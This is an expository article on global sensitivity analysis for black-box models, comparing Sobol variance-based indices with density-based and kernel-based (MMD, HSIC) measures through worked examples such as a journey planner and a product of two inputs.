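# Kernel-based sensitivity measures (HSIC and MMD) and Sobol indices for explaining which inputs a black-box model depends on

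## What it means for a model to depend on an input

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. Engineers use it to decide which uncertain quantities in a simulation to measure better and which to leave at a default value. Machine-learning researchers use the same mathematics to explain the predictions of neural networks. The best-known measures, the Sobol indices, divide the variance of the output among the inputs. Newer measures, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), compare whole distributions using kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are.

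All of these measures treat the model as a black box, a function f that the analyst can run on any inputs X_1 to X_d to get the output Y = f(X_1, ..., X_d), without seeing the steps between. Those steps may be secret. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) points out that companies often rent neural networks through a web interface that returns only predictions. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) also uses "black box" for models whose steps are open to inspection but too complex to follow.

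Sensitivity analysis grew out of the design of experiments. In the 1970s and 1980s, as computing power became available, engineers and statisticians extended the planning of physical experiments to experiments on computer codes. Machine-learning researchers came to the same questions largely on their own, and Scholbeck and colleagues list several ideas they rediscovered. One is a decomposition that Hoeffding published in 1948, which underlies the Sobol indices and is known in machine learning as functional ANOVA. Machine-learning researchers now borrow from sensitivity analysis more deliberately. Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to image classifiers, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) used a kernel dependence measure to explain black-box models. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), Sobol indices have been the gold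 standard in engineering, and the newer explanation methods complement rather than replace them.

### A journey planner

Suppose a journey planner predicts how many minutes a trip to work will take. It has three inputs, which are the vehicle (train or bus), the traffic (light or heavy) and the date (odd or even). It always predicts 30 minutes for the train. For the bus, it predicts 20 minutes in light traffic and 40 in heavy traffic. The date makes no difference. Someone who does not know this rule wants to find out which inputs matter.

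The outsider first makes the inputs random, here by tossing a separate fair coin for each. The output Y is then random too, and equals 20, 30 or 40 minutes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These values and their probabilities are the distribution of Y, written P_Y. Its mean, E(Y), is 30 minutes. Its variance, Var Y, is the average squared distance from the mean. Half the trips last exactly 30 minutes and the other half differ from the mean by 10 minutes, so the variance is half of 100, or 50.

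We can fix one input and let the others vary. In light traffic, the trip lasts 20 or 30 minutes with equal probability. This is the conditional distribution of Y given light traffic, and its mean, called the conditional mean, is 25 minutes. In heavy traffic, the conditional mean is 35. The train always takes 30 minutes, while the bus takes 20 or 40. The vehicle therefore changes the distribution of Y, but the conditional mean is 30 for both. The distribution of Y is the same on odd and even days, which means that Y is independent of the date.

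The planner's average trip time does not depend on the vehicle, but a traveller who has to be at work by nine would still want to know which vehicle it is. Much of the debate over Sobol indices and their alternatives is about whether the planner depends on the vehicle in a case like this.

### One prediction, or all of them

The words "local" and "global" each have two meanings in this literature, which causes some confusion. In work on simulators, a local analysis starts at a single point, changes one input slightly while keeping the rest constant, and records the change in the output, with no randomness involved. A global analysis varies all the inputs at once and treats both inputs and output as random, as Scholbeck and colleagues explain. In machine learning, a local method explains one prediction, such as why a classifier labelled a particular photograph a lynx, while a global method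 describes the model's behaviour over the whole range of its inputs. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) uses the machine learning meanings and names LIME and Shapley values as two of the most widely used local methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) adds a separate distinction between methods that score a feature by how the output reacts to perturbing it, as sensitivity analysis does, and methods that score it by how well it predicts the output.

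A local explanation in the machine-learning sense can still use random inputs. Fel and colleagues take one image, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each region, and fade the region towards a baseline such as black by that amount. The random numbers are the inputs X_i, and the classifier's score for the image is Y. The formulas for the indices are the same as for a simulator whose inputs range over engineering tolerances, even though these inputs only vary a single image.

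However, the specified input distribution matters. If heavy traffic occurs on one day in ten instead of one in two, the bus averages 22 minutes and the train 30, so the vehicle now shifts the mean even though the planner is unchanged. An importance score therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of its inputs.

### The general recipe

An input matters if fixing it changes the distribution of the output. To turn this into a number, choose a measure d(P, Q) of how far apart two distributions lie. For each value of X_i, compute the distance between P_Y and the conditional distribution P_{Y|X_i}. Then average over the values of X_i, weighting each by its probability:

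S_i = E[ d(P_Y, P_{Y|X_i}) ]

Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, takes this formula from Baucells and Borgonovo and derives many existing indices from it. The crudest choice of d is the squared difference between the means, which makes the index the average of (E(Y) − E(Y|X_i))². Because the conditional means average to E(Y), this equals Var E(Y|X_i), the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. Dividing by Var Y turns it into a share of the variance. For the traffic, the conditional means of 25 and 35 each lie 5 minutes from 30, so the numerator is 25 and the share is one half. For the vehicle, the share is zero.

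Variance is also an awkward measure of uncertainty because it can increase when we learn the value of an input. Learning that the traveller will take the bus raises the variance of the trip from 50 to 100. *Moment Independent Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola, 2012) makes the same point with the model Y = e^{X_1} |sin X_2|, where learning that X_2 equals 1 increases the output variance. According to classical utility theory, which that paper and others cite, variance fully describes a decision-maker's uncertainty in two cases, when the output is normally distributed and when the decision-maker has a quadratic utility function.

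Borgonovo (2007), in *A new uncertainty importance measure*, therefore compared entire densities. Write p_Y for the density of Y and p_{Y|X_i} for its density once X_i has a known value. The index is

δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ |p_Y(y) − p_{Y|X_i}(y)| dy ]

The integral is the area between the two curves, which is at most 2, so the factor ½ keeps δ_i between 0 and 1. Half the area is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. The planner's output has no density, but *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the index to such cases by starting from total variation directly, with a sum in place of the integral. On the train, the probability of a 30-minute trip rises from 1/2 to 1, and the probabilities of 20 and 40 minutes each fall from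 1/4 to 0. Half the sum of the absolute changes is 1/2. The bus also gives 1/2, so δ for the vehicle is 0.5. The same calculation for the traffic gives 0.25.

So the two indices rank the inputs in opposite orders. The first-order Sobol index is one half for the traffic and zero for the vehicle (the other half of the variance comes from their interaction), while Borgonovo's index is higher for the vehicle.

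Borgonovo calls an index of this kind "moment independent" because its definition does not refer to any moment of Y. A moment is the average of a power of Y, such as the mean, or of a power of its distance from the mean, such as the variance. Park and Ahn (1994) and Chun and colleagues (2000) had also measured shifts in the output distribution, but each scored one specific change in what the analyst knows about an input, whereas Borgonovo averages over all the values the input can take. The class has since widened, and Borgonovo (2016), in *Moment independent and reliability-based importance measures*, also includes measures that compare cumulative distribution functions or the value of information.

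Borgonovo and colleagues prove that δ stays the same under any increasing transformation of the output. This is useful in practice because engineers often take logarithms of quantities that span several orders of magnitude. A Sobol index keeps its value only under linear transformations. If the planner reported the logarithm of the minutes, the first-order Sobol index of the vehicle would move from zero to about 0.01, a small change here that results only from taking the logarithm.

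The Sobol indices of independent inputs and their interactions add up to 1, and an analyst can subtract the separate effects of two inputs from their joint effect to isolate their interaction. Da Veiga notes in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) that total variation has no such decomposition. The same subtraction with total variation gives a number, but that number is not guaranteed to measure only the interaction.

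The recipe can also miss dependence when the analyst applies it to one input at a time, whatever the choice of d. For example, a staircase lamp may have a switch at each end and be lit whenever the switches are in different positions. If an independent fair coin toss sets each switch, learning one position leaves the lamp's chance of being lit at one half. Each switch therefore scores zero, although the two together determine whether the lamp is lit. The analyst can detect this kind of dependence by fixing a group of inputs at once. The recipe keeps the same form for groups, but the result can be harder to estimate.

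### Why densities are a bottleneck

Total variation is one of the f-divergences. Each is defined by a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, written φ here because f is the model. The divergence is the average of φ(p_Y / p_{Y|X_i}) over the conditional distribution. Taking φ(t) = |t − 1| gives twice Borgonovo's index, and φ(t) = −ln t gives the mutual information between X_i and Y, which is the average amount that learning X_i reduces the uncertainty about Y. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) defines one index for the whole family, partly because there is no general agreement that total variation is the right distance.

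Park and Ahn used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p_Y / p_{Y|X_i}) over the unconditional distribution. This divides by zero whenever fixing an input removes part of the output's range. Borgonovo and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the Ishigami function, a standard test case with Y = sin X_1 + 7 sin² X_2 + 0.1 X_3⁴ sin X_1 and inputs uniform between −π and π. The output ranges from −10.74 to 17.74, but it is never negative when X_1 is between 0 and π. Mutual information uses the two distributions in the opposite order, which avoids dividing by zero because the conditional range always lies inside the full one.

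| Input of the planner | First-order Sobol index | Borgonovo's δ | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Traffic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the planner these are sums over three possible outputs, but for a real model they have to be estimated from runs. Borgonovo used a double loop, which draws a value of X_i, runs the model many times with that value to get a conditional density, and repeats this for many values. With 1,000 values and 1,000 runs for each, three inputs require three million runs. This is now much less of a problem, because Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith, in *Global sensitivity measures from given data*, estimate such indices from a single existing sample of inputs and outputs. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke (2016), in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Estimation*, give one proof that this single-loop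 approach converges for a broad class of measures.

Estimating the density is the harder problem. With one input and one numerical output, the density has two dimensions, and Da Veiga was able to estimate it on simple test functions with 500 runs. The dimension increases if the group contains more inputs or the output is a curve or a map. With ten bins per axis, two axes give 100 cells to fill with data, and ten axes give ten billion. Estimating the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities directly helps, because the formula uses only that ratio. But Da Veiga judges that this also fails in high dimension and calls the estimation infeasible there.

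Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) report in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the natural estimate of total variation, which compares two samples directly, does not converge to the true distance. Two finite samples from a continuous distribution almost surely have no value in common, so the estimate takes its maximum value however large the samples are, even when both come from the same distribution.

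Far more effort has gone into estimating mutual information, including neural networks that learn the density ratio. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) attributes that effort to the difficulty of data such as images with thousands of pixels. The difficulty seems to remain. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that no type of estimator was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods, which need little compute, do best in low dimension. Some neural estimators were almost exact on compressed versions of small photographs but failed completely on the raw pixels. They also argue that an estimator which assumes nothing about the distributions cannot return more than the logarithm of its sample size, so a true value of 20 (in natural-log units) would need nearly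 500 million samples. This limit affects sensitivity analysis because a group containing every relevant input determines the output of a deterministic model, and if that output is continuous, the mutual information between them is infinite.

Density-based indices can still be useful for one input at a time, but they are poorly suited to groups of inputs and complicated outputs. The MMD avoids density estimation because it measures the distance between distributions using only averages of a kernel over pairs of draws. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a bounded kernel, the error of its estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size in any dimension, so halving the error takes about four times as many draws. For the Wasserstein distance, which also requires no density, the rate they guarantee in ten dimensions would require about a thousand times as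 many draws to halve the error.

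## Sobol indices and the conditional mean

Sobol indices also avoid density estimation, because they use only averages of the output. They are popular because, when the inputs are independent, the variance of the output splits exactly into non-negative parts, one for each input, one for each pair of inputs, one for each triple and so on. Each Sobol index is one of these parts, or a sum of several, divided by the total variance.

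Fisher and Mackenzie introduced the analysis of variance (ANOVA) in 1923 for experiments with a finite grid of settings. Owen (2012) recounts in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* that Hoeffding's decomposition extended it to general functions, and that Sobol′ reached the same result in 1969 by building functions up from step-shaped pieces. Sobol′ published the indices in 1990, in Russian. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he calls the indices more or less evident and the algorithm for estimating them directly from model runs the real breakthrough.

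### Splitting the model into terms

The decomposition starts from the average output, f_∅ = E(Y). Each input then gets a term for the amount by which fixing that input moves the average:

f_i(X_i) = E(Y|X_i) − f_∅

Each pair gets a term for whatever is left in its conditional mean:

f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E(Y|X_i, X_j) − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j) − f_∅

For any group A of inputs, the term f_A is E(Y|X_A) minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside A. Because the model is deterministic, fixing every input gives Y itself, so the terms of all the groups add up to f.

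For the journey planner, f_∅ is 30 minutes. The traffic term is −5 in light traffic and +5 in heavy traffic, and the vehicle term is zero. The bus takes 20 minutes in light traffic, which is 5 less than the sum of f_∅ and the traffic term, so the term for the vehicle-traffic pair is −5 there. It is +5 for the bus in heavy traffic. The signs are reversed for the train, because traffic does not affect it and the pair's term has to cancel the traffic term. Every term involving the date is zero.

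When the inputs are independent, each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. For example, averaging f_12 over X_1 with X_2 fixed turns E(Y|X_1, X_2) into E(Y|X_2) and f_1 into zero. This leaves E(Y|X_2) − f_2 − f_∅, which is zero by the definition of f_2. If X_1 and X_2 were dependent, the average of f_1 with X_2 fixed would generally not be zero.

It follows that any two different terms are uncorrelated, or "orthogonal". Two different groups A and B must differ in at least one input, say one that is in A but not in B. Hold all the other inputs fixed and average over this one. The term f_B does not change, f_A averages to zero, and so their product averages to zero too. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, so

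Var Y = Σ V_A, where V_A = Var f_A(X_A)

and the sum runs over every non-empty group of inputs. For the planner, V is 25 for the traffic and 25 for the pair of vehicle and traffic, which together make up the variance of 50.

### First-order, interaction and total indices

Dividing each V_A by Var Y gives the Sobol index S_A, and these indices add up to 1. For a single input this is the first-order index,

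S_i = Var E(Y|X_i) / Var Y

For a group of two or more inputs, the Sobol index is the interaction index, the share of variance that appears only when all the inputs in the group vary together. For the staircase lamp, the interaction index of the two switches is 1.

In practice nobody has to work out the terms themselves. The conditional mean E(Y|X_A) is the sum of f_∅ and the terms of A and of all the groups inside A, so its variance is the sum of their V's. For two inputs,

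V_12 = Var E(Y|X_1, X_2) − Var E(Y|X_1) − Var E(Y|X_2)

With three inputs the same subtraction removes too much, because the variance for X_1 alone is part of the variance for the pair (X_1, X_2) and also of the variance for the pair (X_1, X_3). The formula therefore subtracts the three pairs and adds the three single inputs back. The general rule, which Da Veiga states alongside the kernel version of the decomposition, alternates in the same way:

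V_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Var E(Y|X_B)

Here the sum is over all groups B contained in A, and |A| is the number of inputs in A.

There are 2^d − 1 such parts, which is 1,023 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Analysts therefore usually report two numbers per input, the first-order index and the total index. The total index T_i is the sum of S_A over every group A that contains input i, so it includes the input's own effect and all its interactions.

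Computing T_i does not require all those interactions either, thanks to the law of total variance. For any set of inputs X_A, this law splits the variance of the output into the part that X_A explains and the part that remains on average once X_A is known:

Var Y = Var E(Y|X_A) + E[Var(Y|X_A)]

Let X_−i stand for all the inputs except X_i, and use it in place of X_A. The explained part, Var E(Y|X_−i), is the sum of V_B over all groups that leave out input i. The remaining part must then be the sum over all groups that include it, and so

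T_i = E[Var(Y|X_−i)] / Var Y = 1 − Var E(Y|X_−i) / Var Y

Estimating this still takes many model runs, but far fewer than estimating every interaction.

The same law gives each index a practical interpretation, which Vannucci (2026) describes in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*. The first-order index is the share of variance that an analyst can expect to remove by fixing X_i. The total index is the share expected to remain if every input except X_i could be fixed. The first-order index describes an expected reduction because fixing X_i at some values can raise the variance. For example, learning that the traveller will take the bus raises the variance, and learning that it will be the train lowers it by the same amount, so the expected reduction is zero, as is the vehicle's first-order index.

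The gap between T_i and S_i measures how much an input interacts with the others. It is zero only if the model is a function of X_i plus a function of the other inputs, as *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks (2024)* notes. The totals usually add up to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both. Owen shows that their sum is the average number of inputs in a term, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. For the planner, the totals are 0.5 for the vehicle and 1 for the traffic, which sum to 1.5 because half the variance comes from the traffic alone and half from its interaction with the vehicle.

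### A product of two inputs

Let X_1 be 1 or 3 and X_2 be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and let Y = X_1 X_2. Then X_1 sets the size of Y and X_2 sets its sign. Y takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with probability 1/4 each, so its mean is 0 and its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5.

Fix X_1 at 1, and Y is −1 or +1, with mean 0. Fix it at 3, and Y is −3 or +3, also with mean 0. So E(Y|X_1) is always 0, its variance is 0, and the first-order index of X_1 is 0. Fix X_2 instead, and Y averages 2X_2, since X_1 averages 2. The variance of 2X_2 is 4, so the first-order index of X_2 is 4/5 = 0.8. The interaction gets the rest, V_12 = 5 − 0 − 4 = 1, which is a share of 0.2. The terms themselves are easy to write down here:

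| X_1 | X_2 | Output Y | Term of X_2 alone, 2X_2 | Interaction term, (X_1 − 2)X_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

The total index of X_1 is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, and that of X_2 is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The law of total variance gives the same values. Once X_2 is known, Y takes one of two values that are 2 apart, so its remaining variance is 1, a fifth of Var Y = 5. Once X_1 is known, the remaining variance is 1 or 9, which averages to 5, all of Var Y.

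X_1 triples the size of the output but has a first-order index of zero. Sobol indices are all built on Var E(Y|X_A) for some group of inputs A, and this variance is zero if fixing those inputs changes the output's spread, skewness or tail weight but not its mean. The third input of the Ishigami function has a first-order index of zero for the same reason.

The effect of X_1 still appears in the Sobol indices as an interaction with X_2, because E(Y|X_1, X_2) depends on both inputs. X_1 changes the spread of Y when X_2 is unknown because it changes the mean of Y at given values of X_2.

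### Freezing an input

Sobol′ lists fixing unessential inputs as one of three uses of the indices, along with ranking inputs and dropping high-order terms. Fixing X_i at some value x gives a model with one input fewer. The natural measure of the resulting error is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, divided by Var Y, which we call the scaled error.

The scaled error is at least T_i, whatever value the analyst freezes the input at. With all the other inputs fixed, the frozen model returns a single number, and the mean squared difference between the varying output and any single number is at least the output's variance. If the analyst picks x at random from the distribution of X_i, the scaled error is 2T_i on average, because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Sobol′ uses these two facts to show that, for any ε between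 0 and 1, the scaled error is below (1 + 1/ε)T_i with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 1/2, at least half of the possible choices of x give an error below 3T_i.

In the product example, freezing X_1 at 1 turns the model into Y = X_2. The squared difference is 0 when X_1 is 1 and 4 when it is 3, so it averages 2, and the scaled error is 2/5 = 0.4. Freezing X_1 at 3 gives the same error, which is twice the total index of 0.2. Freezing it at 2, a value X_1 never takes but the formula accepts, gives the minimum error of 0.2. The first-order index of X_1 is zero, so an analyst who looked only at that index would expect no error from freezing it.

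The guarantee is fairly weak. With a total index of 0.01, it ensures a scaled error below 0.03 for half of the choices and below 0.11 for nine in ten. Small totals can also add up. Sobol′ gives the indices for a product of eight factors, each depending on one input and averaging 1. Two of the factors range from 0 to 2, and the other six range only from 0.75 to 1.25. The two important inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each and an interaction of 0.110, and together explain 0.768 of the variance. Each of the other six has a total index of only about 0.04, which looks negligible, but freezing all six at once gives a scaled error of at least 1 − 0.768, or about 0.23. The safe procedure is to compute the total index of the whole group to be frozen. This index is never larger than the sum of the individual totals, but it can be close to that sum.

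Sobol′ proves a simpler result for dropping high-order terms, which is that the scaled error equals the sum of the dropped indices. In the eight-factor example, keeping only the single-input and pair terms loses about 2% of the variance. Engineers have stayed with variance largely because of these guarantees. An index of 0.2 means 20% of the output variance, and the analyst can tell in advance how much error an approximation will introduce.

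### What variance counts as large

The common complaint about Sobol indices is that they miss any influence an input has beyond changing the output's mean. Pianosi and Wagener (2015), in *A simple and efficient method for global sensitivity analysis*, prefer methods that consider the whole output distribution when variance does not adequately represent uncertainty. *sensobol (2021)*, which describes a software package for computing Sobol indices, lists output distributions that are highly skewed or have several peaks as cases where the indices are known to work poorly.

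When the model is deterministic and the inputs are independent, the total index T_i is zero if and only if the output does not depend on X_i. If T_i is zero, the average of Var(Y|X_−i) is zero, and because a variance cannot be negative, it must be zero for practically every setting of the other inputs. So varying X_i with the others fixed does not change the output. A total index therefore also detects an input that affects only the spread or the tails of the output. Independence is essential, since with correlated inputs a total index can be zero for an input that matters, as *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics (2013)* shows with two inputs that are copies of each other.

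Total indices detect every influence, but they measure its size by variance. Suppose a delivery estimate is the sum of two independent adjustments. One adds or subtracts 1 minute every day. The other adds or subtracts 10 minutes on one day in 100 and is zero on the rest. If adding and subtracting are equally likely, both adjustments have a variance of 1, so each has a first-order and a total index of 0.5. Borgonovo's δ is 0.5 for the daily adjustment and only 0.02 for the rare one. *The f-Sensitivity Index* makes this argument for any sum of independent inputs with equal variances, and calls the equal ranking unrealistic. That seems too strong, because the equal ranking is right for a planner who judges the estimate by its squared error, though not for one who wants to know what will happen on an ordinary day.

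Yang (2023), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, discusses a less artificial example of a tie, the model Y = X_1 / X_2 with independent chi-squared inputs. X_1 has 10 degrees of freedom and X_2 has 13.978, and the output is skewed with a heavy right tail. The total Sobol indices are equal, at about 0.55 each, but measures based on the output's density, cumulative distribution function and entropy all rank X_1 higher.

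The value 13.978 produces the tie because it makes the ratio of variance to squared mean 0.2 for both X_1 and 1/X_2. But the tie also depends on the scale of the output. The logarithm ln Y = ln X_1 − ln X_2 has no interaction, and on that scale X_1 accounts for about 59% of the variance and X_2 for 41%. In this example, taking logarithms is enough to bring the Sobol ranking into line with the other rankings. If the analyst keeps the original units, the few very large ratios, which come from small values of X_2, will dominate the variance.

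*Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model (2024)* examined a model of how fast a wildfire spreads, under conditions in which the model switches from one formula to another. Wind speed had a far higher Sobol index than relative humidity. Humidity ranked first under mutual information and under Pianosi and Wagener's index, which is based on cumulative distribution functions, while wind was only moderately ahead on Borgonovo's index. The output had a heavy tail, and fixing the wind speed removed that tail along with most of the variance. The paper treats the variance-based ranking as misleading, but a fire service that worries mainly about rare, very fast fires might reasonably disagree.

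### Hidden randomness

The argument that total indices miss nothing assumed that the listed inputs determine the output. Suppose that in the product example X_2 is a coin toss inside the model, which the analyst can neither see nor control. Two runs with X_1 = 3 might then give 3 and −3. X_1 is now the only listed input, and the mean output is 0 at both of its values. The first-order index of X_1 is therefore zero, and so is its total index if the analyst computes it from the mean output at each setting of the listed inputs. Yet X_1 decides whether the output is ±1 or ±3, and Borgonovo's δ for X_1 is 0.5 whether or not the coin is a listed input. More generally, if Y is X times unobserved, mean-zero noise that is independent of X, every Sobol index of X is zero.

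The formula for T_i gives a different answer when applied to the noisy output instead of the mean output. If X_1 is the only input, there are no other inputs to explain any variance, so 1 − Var E(Y|X_−i) / Var Y equals 1 even if the model never uses X_1. This happens because the formula attributes all the noise to whichever input is being tested. *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* (Kotlyarov and Prikhodko, 2018) shows that even moderate noise inflates total indices badly. Its correction adds a dummy input that the model ignores and estimates that input's apparent total index, T_0, which is the share of variance due to noise. The corrected index is (T_i − T_0)/(1 − T_0). This removes the false influence but does not recover an influence that acts only through the noise.

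*Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (Zhu and Sudret, 2020) studies models whose output is random even when the inputs are fixed, such as epidemic simulations in which each person's infections depend on random draws. Its example is Y = X_1 + X_2 Z, where all three variables are independent and standard normal and Z is the hidden noise. Var Y is 2, half from X_1 and half from X_2 Z. The first-order indices are 0.5 for X_1 and 0 for X_2. The mean of Y given the inputs is X_1, so X_2 has a total index of 0 for the mean. The variance of Y given the inputs is X_2², so the ranking is reversed for the variance, with an index of 1 for X_2 and 0 for X_1.

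If the analyst can control the random number generator, Z can join the list of inputs, and the model becomes deterministic again. The total index of X_2 is then 0.5, the same as X_1's. Zhu and Sudret conclude that asking which input of a stochastic model has the strongest effect is too vague, and that the analyst must first choose whether to study the mean, the variance or some quantile. That works when the analyst already suspects which of these an input affects. Estimating the variance or a quantile at each setting also requires running the model repeatedly with the same inputs, or fitting a surrogate model to the whole output distribution, as Zhu and Sudret do.

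The same problem can arise when a machine-learning model is trained on data. A regression model trained to minimise squared error learns the conditional mean of its target, so a sensitivity analysis of the model can't detect an input's effect on the scatter of the data. Vannucci estimates Sobol indices from such a model and divides by the variance of the underlying function instead of the variance of the noisy response, so that the indices keep their meaning at any noise level. The method assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, in which case the inputs affect only the mean of the response. Real data may violate this assumption. If someone recorded many of the journey planner's predictions along with the vehicle and the date, but not the traffic, a regression model fitted to those records would predict 30 minutes for every trip. Both its inputs would have total indices of zero,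 although a bus passenger's trip would still take either 20 minutes or 40.

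## How kernels compare whole distributions

The journey planner's train and bus trips have the same mean time, but the average squared time is 900 for the train and (400 + 1,600)/2 = 1,000 for the bus. Two different distributions always differ in the average of some function of the output. Kernel methods compare the averages of many functions at once, often infinitely many, without the analyst having to write those functions down.

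### Kernels and features

A kernel k(a, b) scores how similar two values are. The most common one for numbers is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 when a and b are equal, 0.61 when they are σ apart and 0.01 when they are 3σ apart. The bandwidth σ sets how close two values must be to count as similar.

A similarity score k is a kernel if it is symmetric and positive definite. Symmetric means that k(a, b) = k(b, a). Positive definite means that for any values a_1 to a_n and any weights c_1 to c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(a_i, a_j) over all i and j is never negative.

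These conditions guarantee that the score is an inner product. The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the quadratic kernel (1 + ab)² expands to 1 + 2ab + a²b², which is the inner product of the lists (1, √2 a, a²) and (1, √2 b, b²). The entries of these lists are called the features of a and b. For a = 2 and b = 3, the kernel equals 7² = 49, and the inner product equals 1 + 12 + 36 = 49.

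The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features. *Towards more interpretable kernel-based sensitivity analysis* (Sarazin, 2024) derives them from a Taylor series as the powers 1, *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on, each multiplied by a constant and by a damping factor that shrinks as *a* moves away from zero. The kernel gives the inner product of two such lists with a single exponential, without listing the features. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut the kernel trick.

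A kernel can have more than one list of features, but we can always represent the value a by the function k(a, ·), which gives the similarity of a to every possible value. For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a bell-shaped bump centred on a. Weighted sums of these bumps, together with the limits of such sums, form a space of functions called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). "Hilbert space" means that the functions have inner products, and therefore lengths and distances, as ordinary vectors do. "Reproducing" refers to the rule that defines the inner product, under which any function g in the space has inner product g(a) with the bump at a. If g is the bump at b, the rule gives k(b, a), so the inner product of two bumps is the kernel evaluated at their centres. By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, every kernel has exactly one such space (cited in Larsen and Alexanderian, 2026,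 *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*).

### The distance between two mean embeddings

To represent a whole distribution P, average the bumps over its draws. The result is the mean embedding,

μ_P(t) = E k(a, t), where a is a draw from P

With a Gaussian kernel, the mean embedding looks like a smoothed histogram. The mean embedding exists whenever the average of √k(a, a) is finite, which is always true for a bounded kernel such as the Gaussian. The linear kernel k(a, b) = ab is unbounded, and its mean embedding does not exist for distributions with such heavy tails that they have no mean.

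The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and Q is the distance between μ_P and μ_Q in the RKHS. To compute it, expand the squared length of the difference as one would for ordinary vectors, writing ⟨ , ⟩ for the inner product:

MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩

The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and the inner product of two bumps is the kernel. The middle term therefore contains E k(a, b), where a comes from P and b from Q. The first term pairs every draw from P with every other draw from P, so it needs a second, independent draw a′. The same goes for b′ and Q. This gives

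MMD² = E k(a, a′) − 2 E k(a, b) + E k(b, b′)

The squared MMD is thus the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

We can apply this to the journey planner with a kernel that scores 1 for two identical trip times and 0 otherwise. Two train trips always match, two bus trips match half the time, and a train trip never matches a bus trip, so the squared MMD between the train and the bus is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that, for this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each trip time. These are 1/4 for 20 minutes, 1 for 30 minutes and 1/4 for 40 minutes, which also add up to 1.5.

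The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest value of E g(a) − E g(b) over all functions g in the RKHS with length at most 1. By the reproducing rule, E g(a) is the inner product of g with μ_P, and E g(b) is its inner product with μ_Q, so the difference is the inner product of g with μ_P − μ_Q. This is largest when g has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and it then equals the length of μ_P − μ_Q.

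The witness function, which reaches the maximum, shows where the two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, using a Gaussian kernel. The witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

### What each kernel compares

The linear kernel has a single feature, the value itself. Since a and a′ are independent, E aa′ is the squared mean of P, and the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means. The first-order Sobol index is based on this distance.

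For the quadratic kernel, the squared MMD is 2(E a − E b)² + (E a² − E b²)², which is zero exactly when the two distributions have the same mean and variance. A fair coin that gives −1 or +1 has mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal distribution, so the MMD between them is zero with this kernel even though the distributions are very different.

For the Gaussian kernel, consider a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and another with mean 0 and variance 4, written N(0, 4). Let the bandwidth be 1. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. If z is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the average of exp(−z²/2) is 1/√(1 + v). The three terms are then:

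- Two draws from N(0, 1) differ by an amount with variance 2, so E k(a, a′) = 1/√3 = 0.577.
- Two draws from N(0, 4) differ by an amount with variance 8, so E k(b, b′) = 1/√9 = 0.333.
- One draw from each gives a difference with variance 5, so E k(a, b) = 1/√6 = 0.408.

The squared MMD is 0.577 + 0.333 − 2(0.408) = 0.094. The linear kernel gives 0 because both means are 0. The next table adds two other comparisons.

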